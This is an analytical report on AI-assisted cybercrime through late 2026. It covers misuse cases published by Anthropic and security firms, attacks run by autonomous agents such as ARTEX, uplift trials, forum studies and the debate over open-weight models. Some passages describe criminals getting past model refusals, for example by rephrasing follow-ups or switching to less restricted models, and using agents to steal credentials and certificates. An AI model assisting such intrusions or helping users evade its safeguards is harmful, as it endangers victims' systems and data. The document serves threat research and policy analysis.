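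Forkast calls this the first publicly detailed case of AI compressing an attack in this way, but Sysdig had observed a rapid AI-assisted attack the previous November. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that an intruder found credentials in a publicly accessible storage folder and had full administrator access to the company's cloud account eight minutes later. The eight minutes cover only the rise to administrator, whereas Sygnia's 72 hours cover the spread through many connected systems.

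### What Anthropic found among its own users

Anthropic published its largest collection of cases in September 2026, covering activity it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable and novel ones, so they show what capable abusers managed to do rather than typical misuse.

The most damaging criminal cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it. One affiliate ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. That affiliate used these and other stolen credentials to get into most of its victims' systems. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

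Another affiliate broke into a software company to reach its customers and stole data from about 200 of them. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic writes that the operators often did not understand the systems they were in and left the details to Claude.

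The criminal who searched the Android apps carelessly exposed the address of his own server and several of his own passwords. During some attacks, the affiliates stole their victims' AI keys and used them to keep working, so the victims paid for the AI use.

A separate Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once. The attacker was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

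A third group sold cheap access to Claude that was really access to another model, and its software stole the customers' Anthropic logins.

Anthropic also describes a French-speaking hacktivist, who broke the law for political reasons rather than money. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records of people's political opinions from a single campaign platform. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites.

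That last detail seems to conflict with Anthropic's summary, which states that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Both can be true if "technique" means a general method, since attacking a flaw in website software is an old method even when the flaw is new. But defenders who had installed every available fix would still have been vulnerable.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The criminals used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic credits the safeguards on its strongest models, and they may have helped, but a simpler explanation for most of the period is that the public had no access to those models. Mythos was never open to the public, and Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so criminals could have misused it for less than three of the nine months. Anthropic can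 also count only the misuse it detected.

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, picking the targets, reviewing what the agents had stolen and deciding how to turn it into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step, so giving agents more autonomy did not necessarily lead to more harm.

### Agents working from a single goal

In November 2026, Check Point reported that it had seen inside the control panels that criminals use to run ARTEX, the free penetration-testing program from the previous section. The operators often did very little after setting a goal.

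Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that the agents stole passwords and signing certificates. Software makers use signing certificates to prove that a program comes from them, so a thief with one can make malware look like a trusted company's product.

The agents were also wasteful. Antipov (2026) reports in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* that they used 36 billion tokens to get three useful certificates. At the prices AISI estimated for its ranges, those tokens would have cost about $430 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $31,000 with Opus 4.6, or roughly $140 and $10,000 per certificate. These figures are rough because AISI's attempts may have used tokens differently, but they show how a cheap open model can make a very inefficient attack worthwhile.

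Check Point's evidence about the AI is strong because it could see the agents at work, but the number of criminals behind them is much less certain. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 control panels exposed to the internet between June and 24 November, more than three times Check Point's total. All but 831 appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The number of new panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

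The number of panels measures interest in ARTEX more than crime. Many of the panels belong to researchers and lawful testers, many of whom presumably tried the program because of the press coverage in October and November. Panels that moved to another address were counted twice. Half of the panels stayed online for eight days or less, which suggests that many people tried the program and gave up, although some attackers may move often.

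The use of AI is less certain in the newest case. In late November, the security company GreyNoise reported a campaign against the servers that companies use to manage Check Point's firewalls. The attacks came from 99 internet addresses and hit several industries and countries, according to *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Arghire, 2026). The attacker got into 24 servers at 22 organisations. Arghire's headline calls the campaign AI-assisted, but GreyNoise only suspects that the attacker used AI, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026).

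### How investigators infer that AI was involved

An AI company's records are the most direct evidence, because they contain what the attacker asked and what the model did. But outsiders can't check them, and the company decides which cases to publish. When Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, independent researchers disputed the account because it included no technical traces they could search for themselves. Check Point Research considers the Mexican case better supported because the evidence came from the attacker's own servers.

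Logs that attackers leave behind are nearly as direct a form of evidence, and more than one party can examine them. Cisco Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, has collected many of these logs. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, it describes criminals who used AI to do the work of a software engineer and in some cases got very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models.

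The finding about closed models partly reflects where Talos looked. The logs came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, most of which run closed models by default. A criminal who runs an open model in a private harness may leave no such logs, or leave them on a machine researchers never see.

Without conversations or logs, investigators must work from the attack itself. Comments and tidy formatting suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show whether the model also ran the attack. A person could have run a script that the model wrote a week earlier. These signs will become even less informative as more programmers use AI. Quick corrections during the attack are better evidence if each one fits an error the attacker could not have predicted. By this standard, the case for an autonomous agent is strong for JadePuffer and weaker for Sygnia's intruder. The evidence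 in Google's zero-day case covers only how criminals made the exploit, because Google stopped them before they could use it widely.

The known cases are also a biased sample. According to IT Voice, every operation in one of Check Point's reports was discovered through the attacker's mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences. Commands from an AI look much like those of a skilled person, so a victim may investigate a break-in thoroughly and never learn that an AI was involved. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) also reports that the more capable users leave far fewer traces on criminal forums, where most of the visible activity is unsophisticated. It gives VoidLink, an advanced set of malware for Linux, as an example of what such users can do. VoidLink's developer knew security well and worked with AI from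 detailed specifications, and the result looked like the work of a professional team.

### Comparing the cases

The cases with enough detail to compare look like this:

| Case | Model | Technique | What AI mainly supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Closed (Claude) | Known | Speed, possibly skill |
| 600 firewalls, February 2026 | Commercial services | Known | Speed and some skill |
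| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Unknown | New flaw | Unclear |
| Lone attacker, 14 companies, June 2026 | Closed (Claude, Codex) | Known | Skill |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Unknown | Known | Speed, probably skill |
| Cloud intrusion, July 2026 | Unknown | Known | Speed |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Closed (Claude) | Known | Speed and some skill |
| ARTEX users, November 2026 | Often open (DeepSeek) | Mostly known | Speed, and skill for some |

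Most of the cases with an identified model involve closed models, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which can only see how Claude is used. The ARTEX cases, which researchers observed from the attackers' side, point towards open models. Criminals may also move between the two. An interviewee told Defense One (2026) that criminals try to get past the safeguards of Western models and, if that fails, "just go to" Chinese alternatives such as DeepSeek and Qwen. He added that ransomware gangs had been relying heavily on these models for exploit code.

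It is clearer that the attackers mostly used known techniques, and the bias in the sample probably doesn't explain this. Even JadePuffer's agent, which could repair its own mistakes within seconds, attacked the production server through a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing as the usual methods in its cases. Only Google's case and the hacktivist's attack on WordPress sites involved new flaws. Undetected attackers may use zero-days more often, since a zero-day is harder to notice, but nothing in the record suggests that ordinary criminals need them.

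Whether AI gave an attacker skill or only speed is harder to determine, because it depends on what the attacker could have done alone. The attacker traced by OALABS is the clearest example of AI supplying skill, since his prompts show how little he contributed. The intruder described by Sygnia followed familiar methods so competently that AI may only have saved time. Many attackers fall in between, knowing roughly what they want from a network but relying on the model to work out how that particular network works.

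Two other pieces of evidence show that AI doesn't replace a criminal's ability to organise and understand an operation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised models and tools into a working operation, rather than for their technical skill. According to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026), a ransomware group called The Gentlemen built one of its tools with AI in three days, but a member warned the others that they still had to understand what they were doing. JadePuffer's lost key illustrates the member's point.

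### How capable does the model have to be?

The documented crimes did not need a frontier model from late 2026, or even from that spring. The data-extortion case came to light three months before Opus 4.5 existed. The operator in Mexico partly used GPT-4.1, which was eight months old when the attacks began. The attacker traced by OALABS used Opus 4.5, and the cases in Anthropic's September report involved no model above Opus.

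Downloadable models have since reached that level, with GLM-5.2 at least matching Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests, so the release lag is already over for crimes like these. Keeping Mythos-class models away from criminals can't remove an ability they had before those models existed. Switching to GLM-5.2 would probably take a criminal some effort, since it might be harder to set up than Claude Code or less dependable on a long job.

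Most of the victims were also easier targets than AISI's newer ranges. The attackers in the firewall campaign went through a long list of potential targets and broke into those with weak logins. An attacker who can choose among thousands of companies only needs a model good enough to break into the worst-defended ones. Attackers need a much more capable model only if they want to break into a particular, well-defended company.

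Publicly available models may already be capable of more than criminals use them for. One of the espionage groups in Anthropic's report, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, without Fable or Mythos. If students could organise this, a well-funded ransomware group presumably could too. Criminals seldom appear to do so, perhaps because old flaws and stolen passwords still pay well enough.

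But some criminals clearly want better models. The attacker who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude must have expected it to be worth the effort. A group like Cl0p, which already earns its money from zero-days, would have even more reason to try. The four to seven months before an open model catches up may still matter to such attackers.

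## How much does AI help an ordinary criminal?

AI mostly helps criminals do familiar work faster and against more targets. It gave beginners little new ability in 2025, when a randomised trial found that people using chatbots seldom completed a whole attack. Agents in 2026 can carry out the same attacks almost unaided, so beginners can probably do more now. The evidence that they can comes mainly from tests of agents without human users and from a few criminal cases.

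### What an uplift study measures

The cases in the previous section show what attackers did with AI, but not what they would have done without it. Uplift studies measure how much difference AI makes. Researchers decide at random which participants get AI, so the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share of people with AI who complete a task and *p*₀ is the share of people without AI who complete it.

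A model's score when working alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person, because that also depends on what the person can already do and how they use the model. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks by itself. An expert who can already solve them all gains no new ability, though the model may save them time. A beginner who can solve none might gain the full 60 points by handing every task to the model, or far less by asking for the wrong thing or giving up early.

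How much AI helps therefore depends largely on how people divide the work with it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which teams intended to work alongside an AI assistant, but many let it take over entire tasks under time pressure. The more people delegate, the closer their results should come to what the model would score alone.

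A trial can overstate how much AI helps criminals. It usually compares people who have AI with people who don't, but a criminal without AI can still buy a ready-made tool. If that tool works just as well, AI adds almost nothing for that criminal, however much it helped the people in the trial.

### RAND's trial

The UK's AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps non-experts carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes tests of 157 participants, half with AI and half without, between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, which for a few included security. They had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The challenges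 made up three attack chains, each of which ran from the start of an attack to its goal.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the effects on completion across the three chains were statistically insignificant, so chance could explain them.

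RAND's summary gives no confidence interval for the 18-point gain, but a rough calculation suggests it could be wide. If there were 80 novices, 40 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 41% to 59%, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. A trial that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain is at least about 31 points, so this one could easily have missed a substantial benefit to novices. It also couldn't measure much on the harder chains, because nearly everyone failed them.

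AI helped the novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. If the same is true outside the laboratory, chatbots may increase the number of people who try hacking more than the number who succeed.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were also not statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slower than the other finishers, so the novice figure would understate how much AI speeds up any one person.

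Safeguards slowed the participants somewhat. The models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people (about 16, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests, would avoid this delay.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, found the opposite pattern in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without it, while less-skilled teams did worse than the experienced ones. Hack The Box puts the overall solve rate at 27% with AI and 16% without.

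This was a contest and not a trial, so the teams that used AI may have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that skilled staff benefit most. But the two results could both be right, because the difficulty of the task affects who has room to improve. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success, whatever their skill:

| Task and person | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points |
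|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, novice | 20% | 43% | 23 |
| Easy task, technical person | 80% | 92% | 12 |
| Hard task, novice | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| Hard task, technical person | 20% | 43% | 23 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The novice gains more on the easy task because the technical person could mostly do it already. On the hard task, the novice still nearly always fails. RAND's gains of 18 and 5 points come from its easiest chain, where novices should gain more.

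### From chatbots to agents

RAND's participants used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of which were at the frontier in August 2025. Participants used the models as chatbots, so a person still had to carry out much of the attack.

That changed quickly. The follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

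They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what almost none of the trial's participants could. This is a reasonable inference, since a person who only has to state a goal needs little skill, but the follow-up had no human participants to test it. A real beginner would also have to find a suitable target, get past any refusals and recognise whether the attack had worked. At least one result was easier to get than it should have been, because the agent saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

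The challenges also had no active defenders, and each was known to have a solution. A criminal can't be sure that a given company has a weakness to exploit, but can move on to another company when an attack fails.

Downloadable models have since passed this level, so RAND's trial probably understates what a beginner could do with a free model at the end of 2026.

### What criminals tell each other

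Trials use volunteers, who may behave differently from criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked at what people on underground forums say about AI. They ran a keyword search on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts and messages, and found 97,895 threads dating from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions. A later sample extended the study to 10 July 2026.

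The researchers describe two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents let one person run a criminal operation that used to need many specialists. In "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding" (programming by telling an AI what to write), chatbots make it easier to get into crime, but the criminal business stays much the same.

Researchers found that, up to the end of 2025, forum members used AI mainly for ordinary programming, where it replaced web searches and cheat sheets. People who could already program found that it saved them time. Beginners got little from it, partly because they couldn't spot or fix its mistakes and partly because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new flaw.

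AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on volume. Forum members used it to write text for websites that earned money from ads, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Many of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

From January 2026, AI coding, especially with Claude, spread widely on the forums. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

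Those complaints fit the researchers' explanation of why AI had changed so little. Criminals can buy or copy most of the code they need, so technical skill rarely limits their business. Much of the work is administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole operation speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

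Suppose a gang spends a third of its time breaking in, and AI makes that part 2.2 times as fast, as it did for RAND's novices. The gang could then do only 22% more work in the same time. Even if break-ins became instant, it could do no more than 50% extra unless AI also sped up the rest of its work.

The study's weakest point is that it relies on an absence of evidence. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving criminals important new abilities, someone would be selling tools or guides on the forums, and they found almost none. This is a good argument for the openly accessible forums they studied, where people readily shared methods for making money from websites. It is much weaker for closed groups, which the researchers acknowledge they couldn't observe. A criminal with a profitable method also has good reason not to advertise it.

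The forum data end on 10 July 2026, the month ARTEX came out. The researchers had found no market for agents that automate criminal work. ARTEX automates break-ins rather than a whole criminal business, but it comes much closer to automating the whole business than anything in the forum data.

### What the industry figures count

Security companies' reports are more alarming. In February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen by 89% in 2025. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the same figure for "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". That wording covers any attack by a group that uses AI, whether or not AI contributed to the attack.

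Attacks by AI-enabled groups can increase even if the total number of attacks doesn't. If 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year and the number using AI goes from 10 to 19, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise 90%, from 100 to 190, while the total stays at 1,000. CrowdStrike's 89% may include a real increase in attacks, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase AI caused. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports that the company's researchers found attackers used AI to improve existing methods rather than to invent new ones.

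*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers what the users of the 832 banned accounts mentioned in the previous section asked Anthropic's Claude to do. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malware. Far fewer (54, or 6.5%) used it inside a network they had broken into, to move from one machine to another.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. But the risk score adds up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough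 detail to classify, which probably left out many people who asked for something minor.

A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This suggests that unskilled users can do worrying things with AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps criminals, because Anthropic has no comparison group of similar criminals who didn't use Claude.

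In a joint analysis by Verizon and Anthropic of 793 Claude users, the median user sought help with 15 attack techniques. Verizon states on its website that generative AI now supports "15 different attack techniques", which is easy to misread as the total. TechTarget notes that some users asked about 40 or 50, and Guru and colleagues counted 482 across all their accounts. Verizon's figures largely repeat Anthropic's evidence, since both analyses cover banned Claude users from almost the same period.

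None of these sources gives the share of all cybercrime that involves AI, and the forum study can't provide it either. Hughes and colleagues found threads by keyword, then had an AI model sort them. The model marked 2.7% as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking, but roughly a fifth of those were irrelevant. That leaves about 2% of the threads found, not 2% of criminals. Some of the keywords, such as "model" and "prompt", also match discussions unrelated to AI.

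### Which way the biases run

Some of these sources probably understate AI use, because AI companies can see only how their own services are used, and private use of open models leaves few traces.

CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it counts, so it has a commercial incentive to define "AI-enabled" broadly, which gives a higher count. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because a report on misuse can make its models look powerful and its monitoring look effective, but can also embarrass the company. Hughes and colleagues have no product to sell, but they openly criticise what they see as hype about AI, and their reading of the forums involves judgement.

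Careless criminals are the easiest to catch, so the known cases probably overstate how much of AI's benefit goes to beginners rather than experts. An expert who uses AI to finish a job in half the time may never be noticed.

Reports from several AI companies nevertheless agree on how AI helps criminals. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concluded that attackers used AI to speed up tasks such as gathering information and debugging malware, but rarely for new kinds of attack. The companies might all miss the same private users, but they have little reason to all play down novel attacks.

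### Ability, speed and scale

AI gives someone a new ability if they can do something they couldn't do before. It gives them speed if they finish the same job sooner. It gives them scale if they can attack more targets with the same attention.

Scale can matter more than ability. If a criminal has *H* hours a week, spends *h* hours of attention on each target and succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of successes is

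(*H*/*h*) × *p*.

A criminal who works 40 hours a week, spends ten on each target and succeeds 20% of the time breaks into 0.8 targets a week. Suppose an AI agent succeeds only 5% of the time but needs just one hour of supervision per target. The criminal now breaks into two targets a week, despite the lower success rate. The criminal benefits only if there are enough targets and he or she can handle the proceeds.

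The evidence for each kind of help varies with the criminal's skill:

| Criminal | New ability | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Weak evidence for 2025 chatbots, stronger for 2026 agents | Suggestive | A few cases |
| Mid-level | Some, for unfamiliar parts of an attack | Strong | Strong |
| Expert | Little direct evidence | Fairly strong | Plausible, with few known cases |

AI has probably done more to help novices break in than to help them profit. The sources on novices disagree partly because they measure different things. RAND's follow-up and the case of the amateur who broke into at least 14 companies both suggest that agents can supply most of the skill needed for a break-in. The forum study examined whether beginners could build something useful and make money from it, and mostly they couldn't. OALABS found no proof that the amateur earned anything either.

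Mid-level criminals know roughly what they want to do and can tell when it has gone wrong, so they can use AI without checking every command. The forum study found that people with some programming skill saved time, and the attack on 600 firewalls shows how a small group can use AI to cover many targets. AI also lets these criminals do some things they couldn't do before. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to Claude.

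Experts can already do most of what AI offers, so they mainly stand to save time. The best evidence is indirect, from Hack The Box's elite teams and from the developer of VoidLink, who used AI to produce malware that looked like a whole team's work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose assessment Koch cites, expects that in the near term only highly capable attackers will get the full benefit of frontier AI in advanced operations. AI would give these attackers a new ability if it let them find or exploit flaws they couldn't have handled without it. Google's zero-day case may be an example, though it's unclear how much of that work AI did.

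## Has the predicted damage followed?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly linked a downloadable model to damage on the scale people feared in April. However, open models had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for only about three months, which left little time for such damage to appear. In October, researchers using AI revealed serious flaws in software behind much of the web, and attackers exploited them before a fix was available.

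### The warnings of April 2026

The warnings began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that "the fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". Two days later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers with the model would gain a huge supply of zero-day exploits for nearly all software, and that the result would be chaos. On 10 April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster".

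Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models in his newsletter Interconnects, later collected these statements as examples of language he objected to. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he calls Mowshowitz's statement the more reasonable one.

The three statements are hard to test because none gives a date or an amount of damage. They also describe different situations. Wiblin and Mowshowitz discussed what attackers could do with Mythos Preview itself, at a time when few defenders had used it, while Anthropic discussed later models from other developers.

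Official warnings were milder. Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Attacks could change in these ways without causing any single disaster.

More precise forecasts exist for terrorism. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. These predictions can't settle the argument about crime, because terrorists want destruction rather than money. They might use an ability that criminals have no reason to use, and a large rise in ransomware would not count as terrorism.

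### Lambert's case that little has changed

Lambert was already sceptical in April, when Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that attackers would need a harness and a lot of computing power as well as the weights. He guessed that running a model of eight trillion parameters would take about 100 data-centre processors and cost roughly $10,000 a day, so many more people could download it than run it. He was unsure how much specialist training had gone into Mythos Preview and how fragile the world's software was.

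He also expected open models to take six to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, but one reproduced exploit-writing sooner. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. That puts their release around 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

On 6 October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures" and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk. He added that the people warning about open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be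 wrong.

Ariel Blanco's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Lambert qualified his post by saying that he still had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years to emerge. He also pointed out that most documented AI-assisted attacks involved closed models.

Lambert wrote only about 39 days after the weights came out. That is long enough to notice a catastrophe but not a moderate rise in crime. Suppose the monthly number of ransomware victims normally varies with a standard deviation of 15%, and better models add 10%. The average over *n* months has a standard error of 15%/√*n*, so the rise stands out at two standard errors only when

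2 × 15% / √*n* ≤ 10%,

which takes nine months. A doubling would stand out in the first month. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet September is good evidence against immediate disaster and weak evidence against the acceleration that Lambert himself expected.

Public reports also lag behind the crimes. Anthropic's September collection of cases included activity from the previous December, so a break-in that used GLM-5.3 in September could easily still have been unreported in early October.

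Lambert's claim that an open release in April would have been fine is weaker than his claim about GLM-5.3. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Those flaws may not all have been fixed, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August faced software that defenders had already searched with a comparable model. An open release in April would have given attackers and defenders the same model at the same time. The calm after GLM-5.3 therefore isn't evidence that such a release would have been fine, and may even be evidence that the defenders' head start worked.

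### Were both sides judging the same threshold?

Anthropic agrees with Lambert that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier, which would put it level with the frontier in mid-April.

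GLM-5.3 had caught up at writing exploits, but apparently not at hacking as a whole, so "by all measures" goes too far. On Epoch AI's index of many hacking benchmarks, it only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Sceptics had made a similar argument in the spring, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI replied that GPT-5.5 had looked close to Mythos Preview partly because both models scored near the maximum on the tests then in use. On harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. A quiet period after a model's release is informative only if that model has the ability in question.

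AISI used a different threshold from Lambert's when it found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. That result seems to give a later date from which to count, but Mythos 5 came out in June, two months after the model that prompted the warnings, and the ranges test long attacks on networks rather than exploit-writing.

| Threshold | First open model to reach it | Weights available | Time before Lambert's post | Time before AISI's result |
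|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview at exploit-writing | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 39 days | 102 days |
| Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | Not yet available | About 5 weeks |

The relevant starting date depends on the feared harm. Mowshowitz warned of a flood of zero-day exploits, so the exploit-writing threshold applies, and Lambert was right to start counting in August. The network tests are more relevant to the worry that unskilled criminals will use an agent to carry out a whole break-in. By that threshold, Lambert declared the warnings overstated about a month before the period for testing them began.

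### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, a run of serious flaws and break-ins became known as "Black October". Most became public on 21 and 22 October, according to Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter. It lists flaws in several widely used programs and a release of the AI tool LiteLLM that contained a password stealer. It also reports that the hosting company Zeabur was closing after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts.

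The most important flaws were a pair called PHP2Shell. They affected PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and could let an outsider run code on a server. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) gives an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet. That figure probably reflects how many sites use PHP rather than how many an attacker could have broken into.

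AI's part in finding PHP2Shell is well documented. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately found the flaws and built working exploits with frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme to protect open-source software. A human-led audit had already reported one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left it open because they had bigger concerns and couldn't agree on a fix, and because nobody could work out how to exploit it. AI found a way, which made an apparently harmless flaw dangerous. Other projects may have left similar flaws unfixed because they judged them harmless when exploits were harder to write.

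The researchers meant to keep the details secret until the fix was ready, but news of the flaws reached a public forum, and the PHP Group brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon. Attackers were already using the flaws by the time the official fix came out.

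Silcock, a software developer rather than a security specialist, reports that some critics thought the alarm was overblown because AI-written exploits often rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that will run any file an attacker uploads. Later attacks are evidence against part of this argument. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that attackers used the PHP2Shell flaws against control pages that owners of Palo Alto Networks security equipment had left open to the internet. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers reached password hashes and the secrets used for the second login step at a European government body.

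Much less is known about AI's part in these attacks. The break-in at the government body showed "signs of agentic AI use", which is only indirect evidence. The attackers who struck before the fix may have used AI to rebuild the exploit from the leaks or worked by hand. No public evidence ties them to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model.

The second major flaw was in GitLab, a program that companies use to store and manage their code. It received the maximum severity score and could let an outsider run code without logging in. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions that organisations run themselves, going back to 7.0, which dates from 2014.

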